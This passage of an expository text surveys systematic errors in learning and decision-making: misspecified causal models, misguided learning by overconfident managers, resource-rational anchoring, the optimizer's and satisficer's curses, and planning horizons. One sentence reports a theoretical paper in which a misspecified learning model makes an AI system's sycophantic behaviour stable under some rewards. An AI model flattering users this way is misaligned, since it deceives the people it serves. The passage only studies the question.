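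| Share of the time the person takes the supplement | Estimated chance of health with it | Without it | Apparent benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost never | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Half | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| Always | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

The apparent benefit shrinks with use, because the supplement also produces normal levels in unhealthy people, which makes a normal level a weaker sign of health. If taking the supplement costs one third of the value of good health, the only equilibrium is at $q$ equal to one half, where the person is indifferent between taking it and not. If the cost is above one half of that value, the person stops taking the supplement, and if it is below one quarter, the person always takes it.

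Someone who compared health with and without the supplement would see that it does nothing. Spiegler suggests that the person may lack such data, or may not look for a correlation that the causal model doesn't point to. Measuring more variables may not correct the error. Spiegler (2025), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, studies people who try to isolate a causal effect by holding other variables constant but choose the wrong ones. In the supplement example, a careful person might compare only days with a normal chemical level. On those days, they are always healthy without the supplement but only half the time with it, so the useless supplement would now appear harmful.

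In the equilibrium with $q$ at one half, the person's two forecasts are 67% and 33%, which average to the true figure of 50%. Spiegler proved in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* that an agent's forecasts are right on average, whatever the true distribution, if and only if its graph directly links any two variables that it treats as causes of a third. No variable in the supplement user's graph has two causes, so the condition holds. The forecast for each action is still systematically distorted, and these forecasts determine what the person does.

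Leaving out a link between two causes can bias even a model's overall average. Suppose a cellar floods if both of its pumps fail in a storm. Each pump fails in 10% of storms, but when one fails, the other fails half the time because they share a power supply. The true chance of a flood is 5% per storm, but an owner who treats the pumps as independent estimates it at 1%. After seeing the first pump fail, the same owner estimates the chance at 10%, when it is 50%. When failures are positively correlated, assuming independence always underestimates the chance that both happen. Spiegler also proved that the error in the average disappears if all the variables jointly follow a normal distribution, but a flood that requires two failures does not meet that condition.

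### Learning that moves away from the truth

In the supplement example, greater use reduces the apparent benefit and so limits the error. Actions can also make an error grow. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, studied people who overestimate their own ability and have to learn about something else, such as the ability of a teammate. In their simplest case, average output is

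$$a + \phi - L(e-\phi),$$

where $a$ is the agent's ability, $\phi$ is the unknown quantity, $e$ is the action and $L$ is the loss from an action that doesn't match $\phi$.

Imagine a manager who decides how much work to delegate to a team. Both the manager's ability and the team's are 0, so the right amount of delegation is 0 too. The manager is certain that their own ability is 1 but starts with the right estimate of the team. With the right amount of delegation, output averages 0, when the manager expected 1. The manager blames the team and delegates less. This lowers output, which the manager takes as further evidence against the team. Learning stops only when the manager's expected output equals actual output:

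$$1 + \phi = -L(\phi).$$

Suppose each unit of error in delegation reduces output by $k$ units, with $k$ below 1. (This loss has a kink at zero, but a smooth curve close to it meets the theorem's conditions and gives almost the same figures.) With $k=0.5$, the manager's estimate of the team first falls to −0.67. If the manager delegates accordingly and waits for the estimate to settle again, it falls to −1.11. Repeating this lowers it to −1.41, and so on towards −2.

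| Cost of each unit of error, $k$ | Final estimate of the team if delegation stays at 0 | If the manager adjusts delegation | Output lost by adjusting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.56 | −5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | −0.53 | −10 | 9 |

The manager would do better never to act on what they learn. Acting on it does the most harm when good decisions matter most, because a manager who loses more output through bad delegation has more poor results to blame on the team. Heidhues and colleagues proved both results for a wider class of cases.

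An underconfident manager is much better off. If the manager believes their own ability is −1, output is higher than expected, so the manager concludes that the team is good and delegates too much. This lowers output, which corrects part of the error. With $k=0.9$, the manager's estimate of the team stops at 0.53 and the lost output is only 0.47. In this version of the model, an underconfident agent's loss is never larger than its underconfidence, while an overconfident agent's loss can be any multiple of its overconfidence.

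These results require several conditions:

- The agent never lowers its opinion of its own ability. Heidhues and colleagues also allow an agent that is unsure of its ability but sees its own contribution in too favourable a light, and it ends up with the same belief about $\phi$.
- Output rises with both ability and $\phi$, and a higher $\phi$ calls for a higher action.
- Higher ability calls for the same action or a lower one. This is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Learning still makes matters worse if the best action depends on ability in the same direction as on $\phi$, but much less strongly.
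- The agent starts with an action that is not too far from the best one.

The third condition fails if output depends only on effort and on the total ability of the manager and the team. The manager then underestimates the team's ability by exactly as much as they overestimate their own, so they get the total right and choose the optimal level of effort.

Heidhues and colleagues call their evidence for the mechanism casual. It includes reports of managers who respond to a subordinate's disappointing work with tighter control, which lowers the subordinate's motivation. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* tests the mechanism more directly. Biased participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and being able to experiment and gather new information sometimes made matters worse. These results support the mechanism in the laboratory but don't show how common it is in workplaces,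 where people can also ask others what they think of the team.

### How far the premises hold

Berk's theorem and the equilibria built on it assume that the learner never doubts its set of models. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that a Berk-Nash equilibrium only requires a model to fit better than the others in the set, so the agent may hold a model that its own data refute. The rain forecaster holds such a model. If it rained on half of all days, the chance of 30 or fewer wet days in 100 would be about 1 in 25,000. A forecaster who checked the model against the data this way would look for a third model. The instructor could likewise plot second performances against first ones and see that they are unrelated.

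Other agents would find nothing wrong with their models. The salesperson who visits only large shops predicts 30% and gets 30%. The manager eventually predicts average output correctly, and Heidhues and colleagues proved that the remaining variation also looks just like ordinary noise. So an error is most likely to survive where the agent's own choices have removed the evidence against it, and this is also where it is most reasonable to assume that the agent never doubts its models.

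The second premise is that behaviour settles down. It need not, though Esponda and Pouzo proved that if it does, the result is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 and sell 34 units on average, or charge 10 and sell 2. The low price brings in more revenue, 68 against 20. The monopolist thinks that average sales are $a - b \times \text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5, while the true values are 42 and 4. As long as it charges 2, the best-fitting line is $40 - 3 \times \text{price}$, which predicts 10 sales at the high price and makes that price look better. But when it charges 10, every line that fits makes the low price look better. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36. It then expects about 6.7 sales at the high price, more than three times the true figure.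 *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers learners whose behaviour never settles. Their beliefs stay close to the models that best fit the mix of actions they have taken so far, so an observer has to track that mix to predict what they will believe.

A learning problem can also have several equilibria. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a learner that uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing a model at random according to its current beliefs and acting as if that model were true. When each of two models recommends an action whose results favour that same model, the learner can end up with either. An observer can calculate the probability of each outcome but can't tell in advance which one a particular learner will reach. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves that only some Berk-Nash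 equilibria can be the end point of learning.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the theory to an AI system that chooses between sycophantic and honest behaviour. With a correct model, the system has a single best choice unless the two are tied. With the paper's misspecified model, the rewards determine whether sycophancy, honesty, both or neither can be stable. Whether this theoretical result describes real AI systems depends on whether they learn as the paper assumes.

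The theory takes the set of models as given. Esponda and Pouzo list possible reasons why an agent's set leaves out the truth, including the complexity of better models, the cost of attention and the wish to avoid overfitting. Spiegler (2014) adds another possible reason, missing data. If one set of records covers the supplement and the chemical level, and another covers the chemical level and health, nobody can see from either how the supplement relates to health. A person who fills in each set's gaps from the other ends up with the same false beliefs as the supplement user.

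Sets of models can also change through competition. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) studies when misspecified learning should persist. It compares the actual payoffs of agents with different models when those payoffs also depend on what others do. The salesperson who merges all shops earns 0.6 per visit, while a colleague who keeps separate rates can earn 0.9. If salespeople copy whoever earns most, the merged model should disappear unless keeping separate records costs more than 0.3 per visit.

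## Errors from too little computation

An agent with a correct model can still make errors by calculating too little, unlike the overconfident manager and the supplement user, who calculate correctly with false models. In the earlier house sale, an owner who holds out for 15,000 dollars until the final day can expect an average of 15,000 dollars with one offer to come, 16,250 with two and 16,875 with three. Suppose the owner knows the distribution of offers exactly but calculates only the final-day figure and reuses it on earlier days. The owner's forecast will then be 1,250 dollars too low with two offers to come and 1,875 too low with three. It will never be too high, because extra offers raise the expected price.

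More thinking would remove this error, but the supplement user would still expect the supplement to work, because their causal model implies that it will. An observer can therefore often tell a poor calculation from a poor model by giving the agent more time and seeing whether the error goes away.

### The price of thinking

Thinking takes time that the agent could spend on something else, so it may do well to stop before its answer is right. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, made this idea into a method for modelling the mind. They define the best procedure for a given task as

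$$h^\star = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{h \in H}\; \Big\{ E[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - E[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \mid h] \Big\}.$$

$H$ is the set of procedures the mind can carry out, and $u$ is how useful the resulting judgement or decision is. The cost depends on how long the procedure takes ($t_h$), how much mental capacity it occupies ($\rho$) and how valuable that capacity would be for other tasks ($\lambda$). A researcher specifies the task, lists the available mental operations and their costs, derives the best procedure and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions about the task or the mind and starts again.

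Simon objected that Stigler's car buyer would find it too hard to work out how long to search. Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved that problem already, so the buyer just follows the resulting procedure instead of solving the equation. Their argument applies only where people have had enough relevant experience and where mistakes have mattered. They accept that it gives no reason to expect people to think well about astronomy, for example, since few people lose anything by being wrong about it. The procedure also only has to work well on average across the situations for which it developed, so one foolish decision doesn't refute the theory.

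Stopping a calculation early doesn't always bias a prediction. Suppose an agent knows that a prize is behind the left of two doors 70% of the time. It simulates the outcome once and opens the door that had the prize in the simulation. It will predict "left" 70% of the time, so its predictions are right on average and its error is noise. But it will win only 58% of the time, while always choosing left would win 70%. According to a 2014 analysis by Vul and colleagues, described by Lieder and Griffiths, a single simulation is still the best policy if acting takes at most three times as long as simulating. An unfinished calculation tends to produce a systematic error when it starts from a particular guess and gradually moves away from it.

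### Anchoring as early stopping

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The people then estimated the number of countries, and their estimates were too close to the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from an initial figure, the anchor, and adjust it too little.

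A small calculation shows why it may be sensible to adjust too little. Suppose the first guess is 50 units too low. Each step of thought removes 20% of the remaining error and costs as much as 2 units of error. After $n$ steps the total cost is

$$50 \times 0.8^n + 2n.$$

Another step is worthwhile only if it removes more than 2 units of error, which happens when the remaining error is above 10. After seven steps the error is 10.5, so the agent takes one more. After eight it is 8.4, so the agent stops with an estimate that is still too low. If the first guess had been 50 units too high, the final estimate would be 8.4 units too high.

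| Cost of a step, in units of error | Steps taken | Error left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 20.5 |

Doubling the penalty for each unit of error has the same effect on the number of steps as halving the cost of a step.

The agent doesn't know how far its first guess is from the truth, or it would correct the guess in one step. It therefore has to choose the number of steps from experience with similar questions, and the calculation above still holds if 50 units is the average distance between first guess and truth. Eight steps always leave 16.8% of the initial distance, so the bias grows in proportion to the distance between the anchor and the truth. For example, a guess that starts 100 units away ends 16.8 units away.

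*Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) proposes a model in which an agent begins with a starting value as its estimate, then repeatedly considers a random change and accepts or rejects it. With enough steps, the estimates would match the agent's correct beliefs. They become accurate enough for a reasonable decision much earlier, while they are still biased towards the starting value.

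### Predicting a bus

If people stop adjusting an estimate when further thought isn't worth it, they should adjust less when delays are penalized and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested this with two online experiments in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. Participants saw a bus timetable, ten past departures and the time at which a passenger reached the stop, and predicted when the passenger would leave. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points per second, 10 points per unit of error, both, or neither.

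In the first experiment, participants received no anchor, so the researchers inferred each person's starting guess from the pattern of predictions. In the second, they began each trial by asking whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time, which was early on half the trials and late on the other half. After exclusions, the experiments had 24 and 43 participants. The table gives the average adjustment as a share of the distance from the estimated anchor to the actual departure time.

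| Incentives | No anchor supplied | Anchor supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Both incentives had the predicted effect in both experiments. The prediction could have failed for supplied anchors, because Epley and Gilovich had argued in 2006 that people adjust only from anchors they come up with themselves.

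The percentages alone are harder to interpret. People predicted times that were too late for buses that left early and too early for buses that left late, which Lieder and colleagues count as anchoring. But the computer drew each departure time at random, so even a perfect forecaster would have shown this pattern. The effect of the supplied anchor is better evidence of a distortion. Participants predicted a delay of 12.1 minutes after a late anchor and 10.0 after an early one, although the anchors were in random order and contained no information about the bus. Some of this gap may be because people took the number in the question as a hint.

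The theory predicts the direction of adjustment better than the amount. When slow answers were penalized and errors were not, the best policy was to answer without adjusting, yet people adjusted by about a fifth or a quarter of the distance. Perhaps they disliked being wrong even when it lost them no points. The experiments used only two levels of each penalty, so they can't show whether people adjust gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

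### Shortcuts learned from common questions

An agent that repeatedly faces similar questions can avoid most of the calculation by learning to go straight from question to answer. *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to explain why people combining a base rate with new evidence give too little weight to the base rate in some studies (base-rate neglect) and too little to the evidence in others. In this theory, the mind has a recognition model, which can be a small neural network trained to output the right belief for each question. Because its capacity is limited, it becomes accurate on the most common questions at the expense of the others.

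An invented example with two clinics shows how this can produce opposite errors. At the first clinic, half the patients come from a group in which 10% have an illness and half from a group in which 90% do, and the test is right 60% of the time. At the second, the two groups have rates of 40% and 60%, and the test is right 90% of the time. A trainee at each clinic can learn a rule that uses only one piece of information. The first trainee does best by using the group, and the second by using the test result. At their own clinics, their estimates of a patient's chance of illness are off by at most 4.3 percentage points.

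Now both trainees see a patient from a group with a 10% rate who has tested positive on the test that is right 90% of the time. The correct probability of illness is 50%. The first trainee says 10% and the second says 90%. Both may know the base rate and the accuracy of the test, so their information about the patient is correct. The error comes from the shortcut, and an observer who knows where each trainee learned it can predict its direction. (The recognition model needn't ignore either piece of information completely, as the trainees do.)

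Dasgupta and colleagues also ran an experiment in which changing the mix of questions made people underreact either to the base rate or to the evidence. This is good evidence for the theory, because a fixed habit of neglecting base rates could not explain both results. They also use the theory to explain why people's earlier judgements influence later ones, and why people judge an argument partly by whether they already believe its conclusion.

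People also reuse particular answers. Lieder and Griffiths cite work from 2018 in which people remembered their own hypotheses and reused them for related questions. Reuse saves the most effort when questions resemble each other, but the error it causes depends on how the new question differs from the old one, as it did for the house owner.

### Optimising the representation as well

The theories discussed so far take what the agent knows as given and look for the best way to calculate with it, whereas Ho and colleagues' maze planner chose what to represent. Davis argues in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that researchers should optimise the representation and the procedure together, because the best choice of each depends on the other.

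Suppose a traveller has watched the bus leave on ten mornings. If the traveller stores only the average delay, predicting the delay on a typical morning takes no calculation, but the traveller can't work out the chance of a delay over 15 minutes. A traveller who remembers all ten mornings can answer both questions by going through them, which takes longer than recalling an average. In a hurry, this traveller might recall only two or three mornings and give a noisy answer. Which traveller does better depends on the questions they will face, and neither knows all of these in advance.

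Davis also objects to the usual assumption that a limited mind approximates the ideal calculation. For many common problems of inference, even an approximate answer can take an impractical amount of computation. Simple rules that don't try to approximate the ideal can sometimes do better with the same resources. These are good reasons to consider more kinds of procedure, but a researcher who can choose the representation, the procedure and the penalty for using it can more easily fit a model to almost any behaviour.

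### Choosing evidence that agrees

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Around 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason observed that people usually look for evidence that could confirm a hypothesis rather than refute it. Some explanations attribute the bias to limited computation. For example, concentrating on one hypothesis may take less effort, and one study linked information overload to a stronger bias. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) reviews these explanations and finds that they offer limited insight into whether the bias is rational. It argues that choosing sources that agree with one's beliefs can be the best way to avoid a wrong conclusion.

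Their model uses the mathematics of quantum probability, but an ordinary example shows the same effect. A reader thinks energy prices have an 80% chance of rising and can consult one newspaper before deciding which outcome to bet on.

| Newspaper | Reports a rise if prices will rise | Reports a rise if they won't | Chance of a rise after a report of no rise | Chance of a wrong bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
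| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 63% | 20% |
| Leans towards a rise | 95% | 55% | 31% | 15% |
| Leans against a rise | 45% | 5% | 70% | 20% |

Only the newspaper that shares the reader's view can change the reader's bet. When it reports no rise, the report is strong evidence because it goes against the newspaper's slant. The other two newspapers are useless to this reader, who would bet on a rise whatever they reported.

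In Brody and colleagues' model, each source and each hypothesis corresponds to an angle, and a smaller angle between them means a closer alignment. The best source is neutral when the two hypotheses are equally likely, and moves towards the favoured hypothesis as belief in it grows. If $p$ is the current belief in one hypothesis and $\delta$ is the angle between the two, the belief after consulting the best source is

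$$\tfrac12\Big(1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4p(1-p)\cos^2\tfrac{\delta}{2}}\Big),$$

with the sign depending on the result. Both results leave the agent equally confident, but in opposite conclusions. An agent that keeps choosing the best source therefore needs to remember only its latest result and how many sources it has consulted. With the angle from the paper's worked example and an even starting belief, the chance of a wrong conclusion is 31% after one source and 5% after ten. Brody and colleagues also emphasise that this chance falls exponentially. The same is true of ordinary independent observations, so the saving in memory is the more distinctive result.

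This mathematical argument is about which evidence to seek. It doesn't justify dismissing contrary evidence once it has been seen, and the benefit disappears if the agent forgets that its source is slanted. A reader who mistakes the friendly newspaper for a neutral one will put the chance of a rise at 63% after a report of no rise, when it should be 31%, and will never change the bet. Evidence that people adapt the bias to their circumstances is mixed. Brody and colleagues note that human studies do not always find that the bias varies with the rewards at stake.

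### Can a suitable cost excuse any bias?

If the agent in the anchoring example stops after four steps, 20.5 units of error remain. Stopping there is optimal if the penalty for each step is between about 4.1 and 5.1 units. Every other number of steps has a similar range, so an observer who is free to choose the penalty can call any amount of anchoring optimal.

The observer also chooses the list of procedures, and anchoring is optimal in the example only because that list leaves out a simple correction. The first step moves the estimate by 10 units. An agent that knew each step covers a fifth of the distance could multiply this by five to get the exact distance to the answer.

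Bates, Sims and Jacobs made a related criticism in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article. They pointed out that the theory uses a different limit for each part of the mind, such as time for decisions and storage for memory, and warned that this invites "just-so" explanations. They proposed using only one kind of limit, the amount of information a system can carry, and analysing it with rate-distortion theory.

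Lieder and Griffiths replied that lack of time and lack of storage are different limits. As a safeguard, they propose that researchers measure the limits independently or test them afterwards. If researchers have to estimate mental effort from behaviour, they should judge the model by how well it predicts behaviour it was not built to explain. In the anchoring example, an observer who has seen the agent stop after four steps can predict that it will take seven or eight if the penalty for error doubles. The bus experiments tested only the direction of such changes, which many other theories also predict. Lieder and Griffiths admit that mental effort is still hard to measure, and that this makes their models hard to refute in practice.

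Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes move from using optimality as a research method to claiming that people are optimal. They replied that they mean only the method, and agreed that people are not perfectly resource-rational. This makes the method easier to defend, but it also means that a model's good fit to behavior does not prove that a bias is worth having. Lieder and Griffiths would reserve the term "cognitive bias" for departures from the best use of limited resources. By that standard, the agent whose estimate ends up 8.4 units too low has no bias, though its estimate is still systematically distorted.

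In the most convincing tests, researchers work out the best procedure before looking at what people do. In one, a computer searched for the best way to choose between bets when the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest. It found a rule that nobody had described before: look only at what each bet pays in the most likely case, and take the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment found that people use this rule for the kind of problem where it is best.

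Other tests have found that people fall short of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent. In a study of planning, people achieved about 86% of that balance, and their individual planning steps agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. In other experiments, people judge which way most of a set of dots is moving and try to earn as many points per second as possible. The rules of this task determine how much time is worth, so researchers can't adjust that value to fit the results. Holmes and Cohen reported in 2014 that people in such experiments spend too long collecting evidence before they answer.

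## Maximising and satisficing on an inaccurate model

An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value can systematically overestimate that action's value, even if its model is unbiased and it calculates correctly. Suppose any of ten brokers would get 15,000 dollars for a house. The owner doesn't know this and estimates what each would get. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars. If the owner hires the broker with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 16,540 dollars, so the sale will bring in 1,540 dollars less than the owner expected, on average.

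James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. To calculate its size, measure errors in standard deviations and let every option have a true value of zero. The highest of $n$ independent estimates is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single estimate is below $x$. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, the highest estimate averages

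$$\int x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx.$$

This comes to 0.56 for two options, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

The curse doesn't depend on normal errors or equally good options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v$ stand for true values and $\hat v$ for unbiased estimates. If the agent picks option $i$ and the best option is really $j$, then

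$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j.$$

The first step holds because $i$ has the highest estimate, and the second because $j$ has the highest true value. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors ever make a worse option look best.

The errors in individual brokers' estimates are only noise. But when owners hire the broker with the highest estimate, the hired brokers' estimates tend to be too high. This is a systematic distortion, and an observer can predict its direction without seeing any of the estimates.

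The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for three equal options. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed. The curse is also weaker when the estimates share errors. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 100 dollars too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent overestimates its choice by 50 dollars on average. If both estimates always have the same error, the average overestimate is zero.

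Picking the highest estimate also favours uncertain options, as the blogger titotal points out in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Suppose the owner knows that nine brokers would get exactly 15,000 dollars and has a noisy estimate for the tenth. If the tenth would also get 15,000 dollars, they will look best half the time. Even if they would get 1,000 dollars less than the others, they will still look best 16% of the time.

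### The satisficer's curse

Of Simon's two routes, settling for a satisfactory option may seem safer than looking for an optimum. His house owner is indeed safe, because an offer of 15,000 dollars is worth exactly that. But a satisficer often has to rely on estimates. Suppose an agent examines equally good options one at a time and takes the first whose estimate reaches its aspiration level $a$. With true values of zero and standard normal errors, it overestimates its choice by an average of

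$$\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}.$$

| Aspiration level | Average number of options examined | Overestimate by the satisficer | Overestimate by a maximiser with about as many options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 1.53 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 44 | 2.37 | 2.20 |

The satisficer's error doesn't depend on how many options exist, as long as one of them meets its standard. Satisficing therefore makes the bias depend on the standard rather than removing it. The bias is small when the standard is low, but an agent with a high standard may do worse than a maximiser that looks at only ten options.

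In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) regards this as the most general form of the problem. He also relates it to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the prize.

If no option's estimate reaches the level, the agent can underestimate its choice instead of overestimating it. Under a rule from *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018), the agent then picks an option at random. Because every estimate is below the level, with a level of 1 the agent underestimates its choice by 0.29 on average. With ten equal options, none reaches this level about 18% of the time.

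If the agent can repeat its choice, disappointing results will lower an inflated estimate until the agent resumes its search. But while one option seems good enough, the agent doesn't try those it underestimated, like the small shops that the salesperson stopped visiting, so its estimates of them stay too low.

### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

An agent can correct for the curse by treating a high estimate as partly luck. Suppose the prices that brokers would really get are normally distributed, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the estimates contain independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction for a broker with estimate $\hat v$ is

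$$m + w(\hat v - m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If brokers average 15,000 dollars and $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1,000, then $w$ is one half, and the owner should shrink an estimate of 17,000 to 16,000, which is the average true result of brokers with that estimate, given what the owner knows. If the owner picks the broker with the highest corrected figure, that figure is still right on average.

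The correction doesn't change the ranking if every estimate is equally noisy. Otherwise it can change the choice. For example, an estimate of $18,000 with a standard error of $3,000 shrinks to $15,300, while an estimate of $16,500 with a standard error of $500 shrinks only to $16,200 and becomes the higher of the two.

All this requires the owner to have the right prior, which is the belief about true values held before seeing any estimates. The table shows what happens with the wrong prior in the first of these cases, where there are ten brokers. The owner hires the same broker every time, and the sale brings in $16,090 on average.

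| What the owner assumes about brokers in general | Price the owner expects | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no correction) | 17,180 | +1,090 |
| Average 15,000, standard deviation 1,000 (correct) | 16,090 | 0 |
| Average 15,000, standard deviation 2,000 | 16,740 | +650 |
| Average 15,000, standard deviation 500 | 15,440 | −650 |
| Average 17,000, standard deviation 1,000 | 17,090 | +1,000 |

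An owner who overestimates how much brokers differ corrects too little, and one who underestimates it corrects too much. An owner who is too optimistic about brokers in general gets almost no benefit from the correction.

Ben-Haim objects to the method because the agent may have nowhere to get its prior. One answer is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used it, and that a similar paper did so a year later. If the estimates vary by more than their known errors can explain, the excess must come from real differences between the options. But with only a few options, the estimate of the prior is rough. With ten brokers, the observed variance is typically off by almost half, which would lead the owner to use a $w$ of about 0.05 or 0.66 instead of 0.5. Hierarchical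 analysis also requires knowing the size of the errors, and it can't detect an error that all the estimates share, such as one from a misspecified model.

Charities are a difficult case because a donor can't easily check a prior about impact if few past programmes have reliable measurements. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that ranking causes by rough estimates of their impact has serious and underappreciated problems.

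Ben-Haim suggests the alternative of robust satisficing, which needs no prior. The agent sets the result it requires and picks the option that would still achieve it under the largest error. If the owner needs 15,500 dollars, the estimate of 18,000 can be too high by 0.83 standard errors before the plan fails, and the estimate of 16,500 can be too high by 2, so the owner should take the second option. If the owner needs more than 16,200, the first option is more robust. However, when all the estimates are equally noisy, this rule selects the highest one, which is as inflated as before. The owner is then better off only because the plan relies on getting the required amount rather than the estimated one.

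### Errors over a plan

A walker can estimate distance by counting steps and multiplying by an assumed step length. If the steps vary at random by about 3 centimetres around that length, the long and short ones mostly cancel, and the estimate is typically off by about 95 centimetres after 1,000 steps. If every step is 3 centimetres shorter than assumed, the estimate is off by 30 metres, because the total from a constant error grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total from random errors typically grows with its square root.

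Choosing the action with the highest predicted reward can make random prediction errors add up like a constant bias. Suppose a planner has two equally good actions at each of ten steps, and its predicted rewards contain independent standard normal errors. If it always picks the action with the higher prediction, it overestimates the reward by 0.56 per step on average, or 5.6 over the whole plan. If it followed a fixed plan instead, the total error would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 3.2.

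Errors can also cause further errors, because the model predicts each step from its own prediction of the previous one. In some environments, though, early errors fade. A ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so a mistake about where it started soon stops affecting the predictions.

### Planning less far ahead

An agent with a poor model may therefore do better with a shorter planning horizon, the number of steps ahead over which it compares consequences. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this using discount factors. A planner with discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, which gives it a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The task has its own discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, by which the researchers judge the result. If the agent knows the rewards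 and has seen $n$ samples of what follows each action in each situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it loses no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A|N_\gamma}{\delta}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, and $N_\gamma$ is the number of policies that could be best under some set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which disappears when $\gamma$ reaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data.

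$N_\gamma$ explains much of the second term. A planner with $\gamma = 0$ always takes the highest immediate reward, so errors in the transition probabilities can't affect its choices, and $N_\gamma$ is 1 if there are no ties. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $N_\gamma$ normally rises to at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$, which is 256 for 10 situations and 2 actions. With more candidates, the agent has more chances to prefer one because of an error, as in the optimizer's curse.

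The formula is too loose to set a horizon. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.5$, its first term is already 98, when no policy can lose more than 100. The experiments are more informative. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 situations and 2 actions, and drew 1,000 data sets of each size from each environment. The best $\gamma$ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65 although $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ was 0.99. The best planners therefore looked about three steps ahead in a task with a horizon of 100. These environments probably favour short horizons, because each action led at random to one of five situations and its effects soon faded. Ignoring the distant future may do more harm in tasks such as selling a house or playing chess.

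Too little calculation has a similar effect to too little data. Jiang and colleagues also tested a planner that had an accurate model but could only sample possible futures from it. In a task where a robot collects rocks, an intermediate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

An agent can choose its horizon by cross-validation, planning with part of its data and testing the plan on a model built from the rest. In the random environments, this came close to the best fixed horizon at every amount of data. The horizon can also vary by situation. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns how quickly the model's errors build up around each situation and plans less far ahead where they build up fast. It learned good policies more efficiently than the methods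 it was compared with.

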